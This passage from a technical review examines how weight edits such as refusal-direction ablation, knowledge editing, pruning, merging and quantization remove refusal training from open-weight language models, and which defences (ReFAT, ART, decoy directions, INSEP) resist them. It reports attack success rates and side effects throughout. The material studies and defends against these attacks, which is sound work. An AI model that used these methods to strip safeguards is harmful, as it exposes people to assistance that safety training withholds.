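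$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*.$$

The columns of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values already stored in the matrix $W$. This is a constrained least-squares problem, and it has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}k_*}, \qquad C = KK^{\mathsf T}.$$

The term $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the output the editor wants and the output the old matrix produces. The matrix $C$, which the team estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions the existing keys use most, so that the edit can avoid them. The change has rank one, like the ablation of a refusal direction.

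For a small example, take $C$ to be the identity matrix, and let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad k_*=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad v_*=\begin{pmatrix}4\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad \hat W=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The old matrix maps the key to (2, 1), so the gap is (2, −1), and the edit adds this gap to the first column. The input (0, 1), which is at right angles to the key, still produces (1, 3).

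ROME handles one fact at a time. To insert thousands, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the difference between the two as one of strictness. ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT treats the new associations as further squared errors to keep small alongside the old ones. If $K_0$ and $M_0$ hold the old keys and values, $K_1$ and $M_1$ the new ones, and $C_0 = K_0K_0^{\mathsf T}$, the best new matrix $W_0+\Delta$ satisfies

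$$(W_0+\Delta)(C_0+K_1K_1^{\mathsf T}) = M_0K_0^{\mathsf T}+M_1K_1^{\mathsf T}.$$

The old matrix was already the best fit to the old facts, so $W_0C_0 = M_0K_0^{\mathsf T}$. Subtracting this and solving for the change gives

$$\Delta = (M_1-W_0K_1)\,K_1^{\mathsf T}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{\mathsf T})^{-1}.$$

MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. Meng and colleagues used it to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The edited model reproduced 96.7% of them, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they inserted the same facts with ROME, one after another, the model reproduced only 21.0%, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

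ROME and MEMIT are closed-form only in their last step. They first need a value vector that makes the model produce the new fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different architecture, notes that ROME finds this vector by gradient descent. The weights stay frozen during the search, and only the vector changes. MEMIT finds its target vectors in the same way. A closed-form edit can therefore still require gradients, though the original refusal-direction calculation is closed-form and needs none.

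Knowledge edits can damage safeguards, but the damage in the best-documented case was mostly local. In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) used ROME to insert a single unethical answer into Llama 2 7B Chat and then asked it other questions. For six sensitive topics, the share of unethical answers to questions on the same topic as the edit rose from 20–35% to 38–74%. On questions from the other topics, the share changed by less than 5 percentage points. Results were mixed on a second set of questions organised by academic subject, and the share fell slightly in health and medicine.

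Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite this experiment as evidence that such edits also break safety training on other topics, though the figures support this only weakly. They are more convincing when they warn that knowledge edits need few resources, change few weights and are hard to notice. *Leveraging Association Context Retrieval in Knowledge Editing to Build White-Box Attacks* (2026) found that knowledge editing could weaken refusals about as much as methods designed to remove them, though a newer model was more resistant.

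The early methods often harmed a model's general abilities, which would have made some edits easier to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that recent methods such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit have largely reduced these side effects. This helps people who correct facts, but it also makes harmful edits harder to detect.

### How much of a model its refusals depend on

Pruning normally removes the weights that matter least. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, turned this around and looked for the weights that matter most to refusals and least to everything else. They scored each weight twice, once on harmful requests with refusals and once on ordinary requests with useful answers. One of their scores is

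$$I_{ij} = \left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|,$$

which estimates how much the loss $L$ would change if the weight $W_{ij}$ were zero. The weights with a high score on the first set and a low score on the second are the safety-critical ones.

In the Llama 2 chat models, these weights made up about 3% of the total. Setting them to zero in the 7B model made nearly all harmful requests succeed in each of three test conditions, while average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before the edit. Removing directions from each matrix instead of individual weights had a similar effect, and removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, was enough. This edit is a projection, like refusal-direction ablation, but it can remove many directions and is designed to spare those that ordinary tasks use. In one case, 71% of harmful requests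 succeeded in normal use while accuracy remained at 58%.

Sparing the weights that ordinary tasks also use mattered. When the team instead removed the weights with the highest safety scores regardless of their other roles, accuracy fell to about 35%. This suggests that the weights used for safety partly overlap with those used for ordinary tasks.

The well-known 3% figure deserves some caution. In a model with 7 billion weights, 3% is still about 200 million weights. The team counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which overstates how many answers were harmful. They also tested only one family of models, from 2023, and Young notes that newer models may spread safety more widely through their weights.

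Whether pruning harms a safeguard depends heavily on which weights are removed. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also pruned weights at random, which noticeably reduced safety. But removing only 10% of the weights this way also took accuracy below 50%, so a developer would be unlikely to release the result. When they instead removed the weights least relevant to safety, accuracy held up and the model resisted attacks slightly better than before.

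### Safety lost by accident

Merging can amount to partial subtraction of a task vector. Someone who mixes a chat model with its own base model in the proportions $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ gets

$$(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{tuned}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{base}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \lambda\tau.$$

People have harmless reasons to do this. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) does it to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. But as the base model's share of the merge grew, safety scores on a test of toxic text fell to roughly the base model's level in both Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed flat, as one would expect if the merge removes restraint without adding knowledge.

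Someone with bad intentions might well prefer such a merge to the base model, which is poor at following instructions. The merge could keep much of the chat model's helpfulness while losing much of its caution. The study argues that these merges create no new risk because the base model is already public and a merge is at least as safe as the base, but this doesn't account for the merge being more helpful.

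Other merges seem to do no harm. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five task-specific Llama 2 models in all ten possible pairs, at two sizes, and on average 0.0% of plainly worded harmful requests succeeded. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), by contrast, cites evidence that merging can weaken safety by accident because the models' weight changes interfere. The algebra suggests why results differ. If two models share a safety shift $s$ and have separate task shifts $a$ and $b$, their average is

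$$\tfrac12(\theta_{\text{base}}+s+a)+\tfrac12(\theta_{\text{base}}+s+b)=\theta_{\text{base}}+s+\tfrac12(a+b),$$

which keeps all of $s$. If only one of them has the safety shift, half of it disappears.

The evidence on quantization is less clear. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites work showing that quantization can erase guardrails while perplexity stays low, so a routine quality check would miss the damage. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found that 4-bit rounding of Qwen3-4B raised compliance with deceptive requests from 43% to 54% and with unsafe requests from 15% to 19%. The second increase is 13 answers out of 300 and could be due to chance. With another common quantization method, compliance with unsafe requests fell to 11%.

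The judge rated a smaller model, with 1.7 billion weights, as complying with 78% of unsafe requests at 4 bits, up from 57%. Much of this increase was probably incoherent text that the judge mistook for compliance, since the share of incoherent answers rose from 3% to 42%.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) offers an explanation for the disagreement. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of refusing, Llama 3.2 3B complied 45.0% of the time at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. Qwen2.5 3B's compliance rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, but only in a test that supplied the first few words of a compliant answer. A third model showed no significant change.

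Kaya then shuffled the rounding errors, which preserves their size but destroys their pattern, and the effect averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the effect. The effect on refusals therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding, and nobody can predict it from the number of bits. Kaya tested only a few small models, but the matched comparison makes this the best evidence on the question. The shifts are small compared with those from deliberate edits.

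Quantization can even repair safeguards. *Q-realign* (2026) restores the safety of a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights by learning some of the rounding parameters, which takes less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. This is a form of learning, although the result is an ordinary compressed model.

### Where the learning took place

A task vector is a record of gradient descent. Each step of fine-tuning moves the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla L$, so after $T$ steps

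$$\tau = -\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla L(w_t).$$

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) likewise describes the task vector as the result of accumulated gradients. Applying it to a model with 70 billion weights takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about $1.4\times10^{11}$ FLOP, which is trivial. But the edit carries over everything learned in those gradient steps, so the training still had to happen, either earlier or by someone else. One person can fine-tune a model and publish the difference in weights, and someone who has never trained anything can then add or subtract it.

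Some knowledge editors, such as MEND, which Youssef and colleagues describe, train a second network solely to predict weight changes. Once that network exists, changing ten facts in a Llama model with 7 billion weights takes less than 7 seconds. Refusal-direction ablation, or abliteration, needs no fine-tuning beyond what the developer did to build the model. A definition limited to edits that rely on training would therefore cover MEND but not abliteration.

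*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of changing a trained model by properties such as the data they need and how much of the model they alter. The table below compares the edits in a similar way and also covers earlier learning. The shares of weights for ROME, MEMIT and MEND come from Youssef and colleagues.

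| Edit | What the editor needs | Size of the change | Learning upstream of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-direction ablation | A few hundred harmful and harmless prompts | Rank 1 per edited matrix; up to 6 in the direction-based variants that Young tested | None beyond the model's own training |
| Adding or subtracting a task vector | A second model from the same base, or a stored difference; no data | Up to every weight | Yes, the fine-tuning that produced the vector |
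| ROME | One new fact and a sample of ordinary text | Rank 1 in one matrix; at most 1% of weights | Partly: gradient descent finds the target vector |
| MEMIT | A list of facts and a sample of ordinary text | Several layers; at most 3.4% of weights | Partly: gradient descent finds the target vectors |
| MEND | A trained editing network and one example per fact | At most 4% of weights | Yes, the training of the editing network |
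| Removing safety-critical weights or ranks | Refused harmful requests and answered ordinary ones | About 3% of weights or 2.5% of ranks | None beyond the model's own training, though one score uses gradients |
| Merging | Two or more models, usually from the same base; no data | Up to every weight | Yes, the fine-tuning of the merged models |
| Quantization | Nothing, or a small sample of text | Nearly every weight, by a small rounding error | Usually none; some versions learn the rounding parameters |

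## What changes in a model besides its refusals

A treaty could exempt weight changes that preserve a model's capability. Whether refusal-direction ablation would qualify depends on what it changes besides refusals. In the 2024 experiments, ablation caused little loss on general benchmarks. Later results are mostly similar, but they also include some large losses and some side effects that no test of ability would reveal.

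### Capability

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tried four public editing tools on 16 chat models with about 7 to 15 billion weights. Many pairings of tool and model failed or went untested, and full before-and-after benchmark scores exist for only three models, each edited with three of the tools. The table gives each model's original score and the range of its scores after the three edits.

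| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HellaSwag (everyday common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.4 → 49.0 to 49.4 | 44.6 → 40.1 to 44.4 | 77.8 → 77.6 to 78.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.7 → 59.0 to 59.5 | 48.5 → 47.6 to 48.4 | 83.3 → 83.1 to 83.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 68.0 → 66.5 to 68.0 | 70.9 → 52.1 to 72.4 | 78.6 → 77.1 to 78.5 |

Changes in mathematics scores ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, both on Yi. The gain is within the margin of error, but the loss is far outside it. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some circuits. That is possible, but the evidence is mostly one tool's single edit of one model, since the other two tools left Yi's mathematical ability intact. The paper's main results also report the remaining refusals only for the tool that caused the loss, so the other two tools may have removed fewer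 refusals.

Young's 2026 study of older and newer releases is a better guide. Young scored 42 edited models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and coding. Each model's average score changed by between a loss of 4.2 points and a gain of 0.9, although one model lost 13.2 points on a coding test. Young also tried a version of the edit that corrects for the rescaling step found in some architectures. On Gemma 4 31B, this lowered the refusal rate by a further 20 points, but the model's average score ended 21.4 points below the original's. The edit usually preserves capability, but someone would have to test each edited copy to be sure.

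One side effect is welcome. In 41 of the 42 models, the edit also significantly reduced refusals of harmless requests.

### Why a small shift in probabilities proves little

Testing a model on many benchmarks is slow, so editing tools often rely on a cheaper check, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how far the edited model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the original's:

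$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)},$$

where $P(i)$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $i$, and $Q(i)$ is the edited model's. If the two models agree exactly, the divergence is zero. If the original is evenly split between two tokens and the edited model favours one of them by 0.6 to 0.4, it is about 0.02. Young's 2025 comparison treats values below 0.1 as excellent preservation and values above 1 as a significant shift.

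The tools usually compute this divergence only for the first token of the answers to harmless prompts, which is little evidence about the rest of the answer. Suppose the original model always picks the right token in a 300-token solution, and the edited one picks it with probability 0.999. The divergence at each token is $-\log 0.999$, or about 0.001, a hundredth of the 0.1 threshold. But the chance of getting all 300 tokens right is $0.999^{300}$, or about 74%, so if any error spoils the answer, the edited model fails about a quarter of the time.

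The measurements support this. Young's 2026 study chose only edits with a first-token divergence of at most 0.1, and its two largest capability losses occurred within that limit. Across 56 edited models, first-token divergence had almost no correlation with the change in capability (−0.03). A measure that covers the whole answer did better, with a correlation of −0.48. It takes an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens from the original model and averages how much less likely the edited model finds each token:

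$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\log p_{\text{orig}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\log p_{\text{edit}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\bigr].$$

Even this correlation is moderate, so the measure cannot replace testing the model.

### Optimism, confidence and political bias

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for changes in models' inclinations rather than their abilities, using a task on which skill hardly helps. Models read analysts' notes about a company on the Warsaw stock exchange and bet on whether its share price would rise or fall over the next week. Fafuła compared the official versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with abliterated copies from a single publisher. The four models made 21,600 decisions in total, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks with five repetitions. The original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

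The edited models still behaved differently. Given the same evidence, the edited Gemma bet that prices would rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). The gap appeared in both rising and falling markets, and the edited models predicted prices no better than the originals. Average stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma but rose by 0.109 in Qwen. When required to write a sentence against their own decisions, both edited models used fewer words of doubt than the originals.

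Every answer from the edited models followed the required format, so the models hadn't simply broken. Arditi and colleagues concede that the refusal direction might represent something like "danger", which suggests a possible explanation. A model that represents danger less strongly might well predict good outcomes more often, though this wouldn't explain why Gemma became slightly less confident. Fafuła had registered the prediction about optimism in advance, but the findings on confidence and wording are exploratory, and the task used only one language and one role. The publisher's exact procedure is not public, so the copies may contain changes other than the removal of a direction.

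The edit can also leave unwanted behaviour in place. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested whether "uncensored" models are free of political bias about Taiwan. Ko presented models with pairs of opposing statements and scored their answers from −1 for Beijing's position to +1 for Taiwan's. Each Chinese-language statement appeared in both the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and the Simplified characters used in mainland China.

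NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt scored 0.58 in Traditional characters and 0.05 in Simplified, a gap of 0.53, and an abliterated copy had a gap of 0.51. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a Chinese model, the gap was 0.29 before the edit and 0.35 after. On control statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, the gap never exceeded 0.02. The bias probably comes from the training text, and removing a refusal direction does not remove what a model learned from that text. In a sample of 740,000 web documents, passages about Taiwan in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those in Traditional characters.

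The edit had some political effects, which differed between the two models. The original Qwen refused in 23 of 27 answers about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the edited copy refused in none. The edited copy also moved towards Taiwan's position overall, though it still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. The main change in the edited Bolt was a greater tendency to answer yes. In Traditional characters, its probability of answering yes rose from 0.22 to 0.51 for "Is Taiwan a country?" and from 0.42 to 0.60 for one wording of "Is Taiwan part of the People's Republic?" Either increase alone would have looked like a change in its position on Taiwan.

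### Willingness and competence

A model that stops refusing may still be bad at the task. In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) measured unsafe compliance and task performance in three small Qwen2.5 models. They removed a refusal direction from the activations at run time, without changing the weights. On requests outside any legitimate security work, the average rate of unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47. On authorised security tasks, such as repairing faulty code, the average score rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Removing a random direction instead gave an average score of 0.47 on the security tasks and did not increase unsafe compliance.

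The samples are small, with ten unsafe requests per model, so the rise is from about 3 answers in 30 requests to 14. In a pilot with fewer prompts, the security score fell in all three models. Before the edit, the models had refused only 17% of the security tasks, so there were few refusals to remove. Fine-tuning on security examples raised the score to 0.87, so these models had mainly lacked skill.

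Editing a larger model can unlock more skill. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) tested whether three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models, could produce training data for security scanners. They asked the models to rewrite 70 safe programs so that each contained an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker tamper with a database. Automatic detectors and two of the researchers checked the results. Each cell in the table gives the figure for longer programs first, then the figure for short ones.

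| Weights | Refused before the edit | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0% / 7% | 32% / 50% | 25% / 48% |
| 7 billion | 73% / 5% | 22% / 94% | 90% / 89% |
| 14 billion | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 88% / 97% |

After the edit, no model refused more than 2% of the time. The smallest model had rarely refused before, and the edit did not make it more capable. It often copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part. The largest model had looked incapable only because it refused every request. These results cover one model family and one kind of flaw, but they suggest that the same edit is more dangerous in more capable models.

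The phrase "capability-preserving" is ambiguous. The edit raised the largest model's success rate on short programs from 0% to 97% if refusals count as failures, but it added no ability if refusals are excluded. The KL divergence doesn't resolve the ambiguity. It was between 1.4 and 1.6 for all three models, well into the range that counts as a significant shift, yet more than 93% of the programs they wrote after the edit were valid code.

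### How researchers count refusals

All of these findings depend on what counts as a refusal. The simplest method, a keyword search for stock refusal phrases, misses refusals that use other words and wrongly counts answers that open with a warning and then comply. In Young's 2025 comparison, a keyword search classed 72.2% of 900 answers as non-refusals, while a trained classifier classed 95.7% that way, mainly because many answers contained disclaimers.

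Researchers compare such methods with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. If two raters each label 90% of answers as refusals, they will agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ by chance alone. Actual agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of only 0.5.

*SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of refusals, compared automated judges with human labels. Keyword matching reached a kappa (a measure of agreement) of 0.37, while the best judge, a language model fine-tuned on human decisions, reached 0.84. Two general-purpose safety classifiers did about as poorly as keyword matching, so using an AI judge does not guarantee accuracy.

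Editing a model makes its refusals harder to measure. In Young's 2026 study, keyword matching and an automatic judge disagreed on about 8% of the original models' answers and 28% of the edited models' answers, and kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, fell from 0.73 to about 0.4. When the keyword search covered only the first 100 tokens, the two methods gave nearly the same average refusal rate, but their rates for individual models differed by an average of 7 percentage points, with neither method consistently higher. Nobody checked a sample by hand, so it is unclear which method was more accurate.

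The measured refusal rate also depends on the test prompts and the random seed. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model refused requests for malicious code 49 percentage points more often than its predecessor, but refused prompts from public sets of harmful requests 7 points less often. When Young repeated ten of the edits with a different random seed, the refusal rate typically changed by about 9 points, and once by 25.

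Judging whether an answer is harmful is harder than judging whether it is a refusal. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compared two automatic judges on answers from unedited Gemini and DeepSeek models. The judges' agreement on refusal, measured by kappa, was about 0.95 for both models. Their agreement on unsafe compliance was 0.47 for Gemini and 0.21 for DeepSeek. Replacing one judge with the other raised Gemini's measured rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%.

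Errors of this size could change the result in a close case, but the largest effects are much bigger. In Young's 2026 study, the original Qwen3.8-27B refused 89.9% of the harmful prompts. A publicly available abliterated copy refused 1.4%, and its average capability score was within one point of the original's. Keyword matching finds more refusals than the judge does in public copies like this one, but even by keyword matching, the eight copies Young tested refused only 23% of the time on average. An edit can therefore remove most of a model's trained refusals while leaving its benchmark scores almost unchanged, so an exemption for capability-preserving changes would allow such an edit.

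## Whether safeguards can be built to survive these edits

If a released model kept refusing harmful requests after someone edited its weights, a treaty would have less reason to regulate the edit. Several research groups have tried to build such models, and some report large gains. But developers are at a disadvantage because they get one attempt, before release, while anyone who downloads the model can try many edits and keep the copy that works best. The defence must also leave the model useful, since a model could pass a safety test by refusing everything.

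### Training refusal to survive the edit

The most direct approach is to remove the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) describe a version called ReFAT in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They fine-tuned models on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones paired with helpful answers. For some of the harmful requests, they subtracted the refusal direction from the activations, so the model could lower its loss only by relying on other signs of harm. They recalculated the direction every few steps because training keeps shifting it.

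When the team then removed the direction at run time, harmful requests succeeded 10% of the time on Llama 3 8B, down from 53% without the defence. The defence lowered the rate from 86% to 21% on Mistral 7B and from 93% to 19% on Gemma 7B. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered the Llama figure only to 51%, so the improvement came from ablating the direction during training. The drawbacks were small. Llama's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, fell from 65.9 to 65.2, and training needed about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning. The team did not test an edit to the weights.

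Defences built against malicious fine-tuning have often failed against weight edits. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) describe ART, a method that simulates the weight edit during training. At each step, ART makes an edited copy of the model and trains against the harmful answers that the copy would give. This lowered attack success from 93% to 49% on Gemma 3 1B and from 99% to 65% on Llama 3.1 8B. The measure is strict, because it counts a request as answered if any one of dozens of edited copies answered it. ART also increased the Gemma model's refusals of ordinary harmless instructions from none to 11%.

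### Spreading refusal over a longer answer

Most models refuse in a short stock sentence. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction and makes it easy to remove. They used existing methods to fine-tune three small models on 5,711 ordinary instructions and 4,289 harmful requests paired with longer refusals. Each of these responses contained a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason.

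| Model | Refusals after the edit, original training | Refusals after the edit, longer refusals | MMLU of the defended model, before → after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 59.6 → 54.4 |

The defence lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.3 points. The larger losses in the last column appeared only after the edit, so they mainly affect whoever tries to remove the safeguard. After the edit, about 11% of the defended Llama model's answers were also incoherent, compared with none of the undefended model's. This would be expected if the longer refusals had tied refusal more closely to the rest of the model. But the team tried only one kind of edit, on models with at most 7 billion weights.

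### Hiding the direction or planting a decoy

An editor has to estimate the refusal direction before removing it, so another group of defences is designed to make that estimate inaccurate. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) presents AMRA, a method that needs no fine-tuning. It changes the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they write small random vectors, called aliases, in place of a refusal signal. It also makes a matching correction to the matrices that read from the stream, so that later layers treat the aliases as the original signal.

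Truong measured the result with a refusal score (not a percentage) on which higher values mean more refusal. After the edit, the defended Llama 3 8B scored 2.16 points higher than the undefended one (7.85 against 5.69). Gemma 2 9B scored 14.70 points higher with the defense (−1.31 against −16.01), but the edit still partly worked. The defense also lowered Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 56.2% to 33.6%, while Llama's fell only from 70.2% to 68.8%.

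*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a decoy meant to mislead the editor. When a request is harmful, a few little-used neurons add a large signal at right angles to the refusal direction. The difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests then points mostly towards this signal, so an editor who removes it leaves much of the refusal mechanism in place. Building the decoy takes about two minutes per run on one data-centre GPU. On Llama 3 8B, it lowered the success rate of the standard run-time attack from 85% to 1.8%, and that of an automated weight-editing tool from 88.7% to 18%. But attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded as much as 65% of the time. The best defence that required training did only slightly better, at 58%.

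*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) uses a similar idea, adding one component that distorts the signal where an editor would measure it and another that restores it in the next layer. In automated searches limited to edits that barely changed the model's other output, the defense raised the lowest refusal rate found from 16.25% to 71.75% on average across four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. The paper leaves more adaptive attacks to future work, and the results for decoy directions suggest that such attacks could matter a great deal.

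Decoys and aliases only work if the attacker never obtains the original weights, though the attacker may know how the defence works, as both Truong and Muhamed et al. point out. A developer can therefore protect a new model this way, but not one that people have already downloaded.

### Making harmful and harmless requests hard to separate

INSEP, the defence by Brugere and colleagues, is meant to remove the signal that the editor measures. Its separability measure is the squared gap between the average harmful and average harmless activations along the refusal direction, divided by the sum of the two groups' variances along that direction. If the averages are 4 and 1 and each variance is 0.5, separability is $3^2/(0.5+0.5)=9$. If training moves the averages to 2.1 and 1.9 and raises each variance to 1, separability falls to $0.2^2/2=0.02$. Without the division by the variances, training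 could lower the measure just by shrinking all the model's activations.

Training repeatedly selects the harmful and harmless prompts that are easiest to tell apart and makes the model separate them less. Other terms in the loss preserve the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests. Without them, the model could meet the training goal by losing the distinction altogether. In Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal direction sorted unseen prompts almost perfectly before training and no better than chance afterward. The trained model still kept the distinction, because a different direction, which the usual edit doesn't target, sorted the prompts almost perfectly.

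Brugere and colleagues then compared INSEP with six earlier defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They used five attacks: four kinds of weight edit, and a trick that starts the model's reply with words of agreement. A classifier scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 1. Since a broken model also scores low on harm, the team combined several measures:

$$(1-\text{harm})\times\min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1-\text{over-refusal})\times\min\!\left(1,\frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{original}}}\right).$$

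Directness is the share of answers that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests refused. For example, latent adversarial training, a general safety method, cut harm on Llama 3.2 1B to 0.003, but the model refused 87% of harmless requests and kept only 66% of its MMLU score. Its overall score was therefore about $0.997\times0.13\times0.66=0.09$. The table gives averages over the eight models, or seven for AMRA.

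| Defence | Harm, average attack | Overall score, average attack | Overall score, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| No defence | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
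| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP's lead is large, but its own developers ran the comparison and used the other defences' default settings. Tuning improved some of those defences considerably. On Qwen2.5 7B, the best of 100 tuned versions of representation rerouting scored 0.763, up from 0.459, though INSEP scored 0.864 on the same model without tuning. The comparison also leaves out decoys and longer refusals.

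INSEP also has gaps. A more thorough search for the refusal direction raised the defended Llama 3.2 1B's worst-case harm score to 0.328, and the team did not test attackers who optimise a new direction against the defended model. INSEP also does not stop fine-tuning: after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the defended Llama model scored 0.717 for harm and the undefended one 0.727. INSEP would therefore make the easiest edit much less effective but leave a short training run about as effective as before.

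### Why small tests overstate durability

ReFAT seemed to work well in its original paper, but in the INSEP comparison it did worse overall than no defence on five of the eight models. The two studies used different models, attacks and training set-ups, so the second doesn't refute the first. It does show that a good result on three models is weak evidence that a defence will work on another. Brugere and colleagues found that the earlier defences designed for this edit had each been tested against at most one attack of this kind, on at most five models.

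Average success rates also make safeguards look stronger than they are, because an attacker needs only one edit to work. If each edit has a 5% chance of removing a model's refusals, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but a test of one edit is still weak evidence of how a safeguard would hold up against someone who can keep trying.

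How well a defence works also depends on chance in training. Brugere and colleagues applied each defence three times with different random seeds, and AMRA's overall score on Qwen2.5 7B averaged 0.416 with a standard error of 0.197. A developer who tested only the best of those runs would have thought the defence much stronger than it was on average. A test that counts only harmful answers may also overrate a defence that damages the model, because a broken model can look safe.

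### Newer models are not uniformly harder to edit

Newer safety training might have made refusals harder to remove, even without a special defence. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation is an editing method that adjusts whole matrices by optimisation instead of estimating a refusal direction. Its developer has said that direction-based edits increasingly fail on recent models. Young tested this in the November 2026 comparison of five release pairs, using harmful prompts that were not used to choose the edits. The table shows how many percentage points more often the newer model in each pair refused than the older one.

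| Older → newer model | Before any edit | After direction-based edits | After Arbitrary-Rank Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Removal did not become harder in every pair. In the Mistral pair, the newer model refused far more before the edits, which erased the whole difference. In both Qwen pairs, direction-based edits left a gap about as large as the original one, so the newer models may just have had more refusals to remove. The OLMo pair was the only one where the edits left a clear gap after there had been almost none. It was also the only pair whose increase stood out from the variation between runs under both of Young's methods of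 estimating it.

Olmo 3.1's resistance also depended on the method. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation cut its refusals to 10.8%, and a publicly available edited copy refused 0.7% of the prompts, with little loss of ability. Young gave every method the same limited search, so the results show how models fare against a modest effort, not how much effort a determined editor would need.

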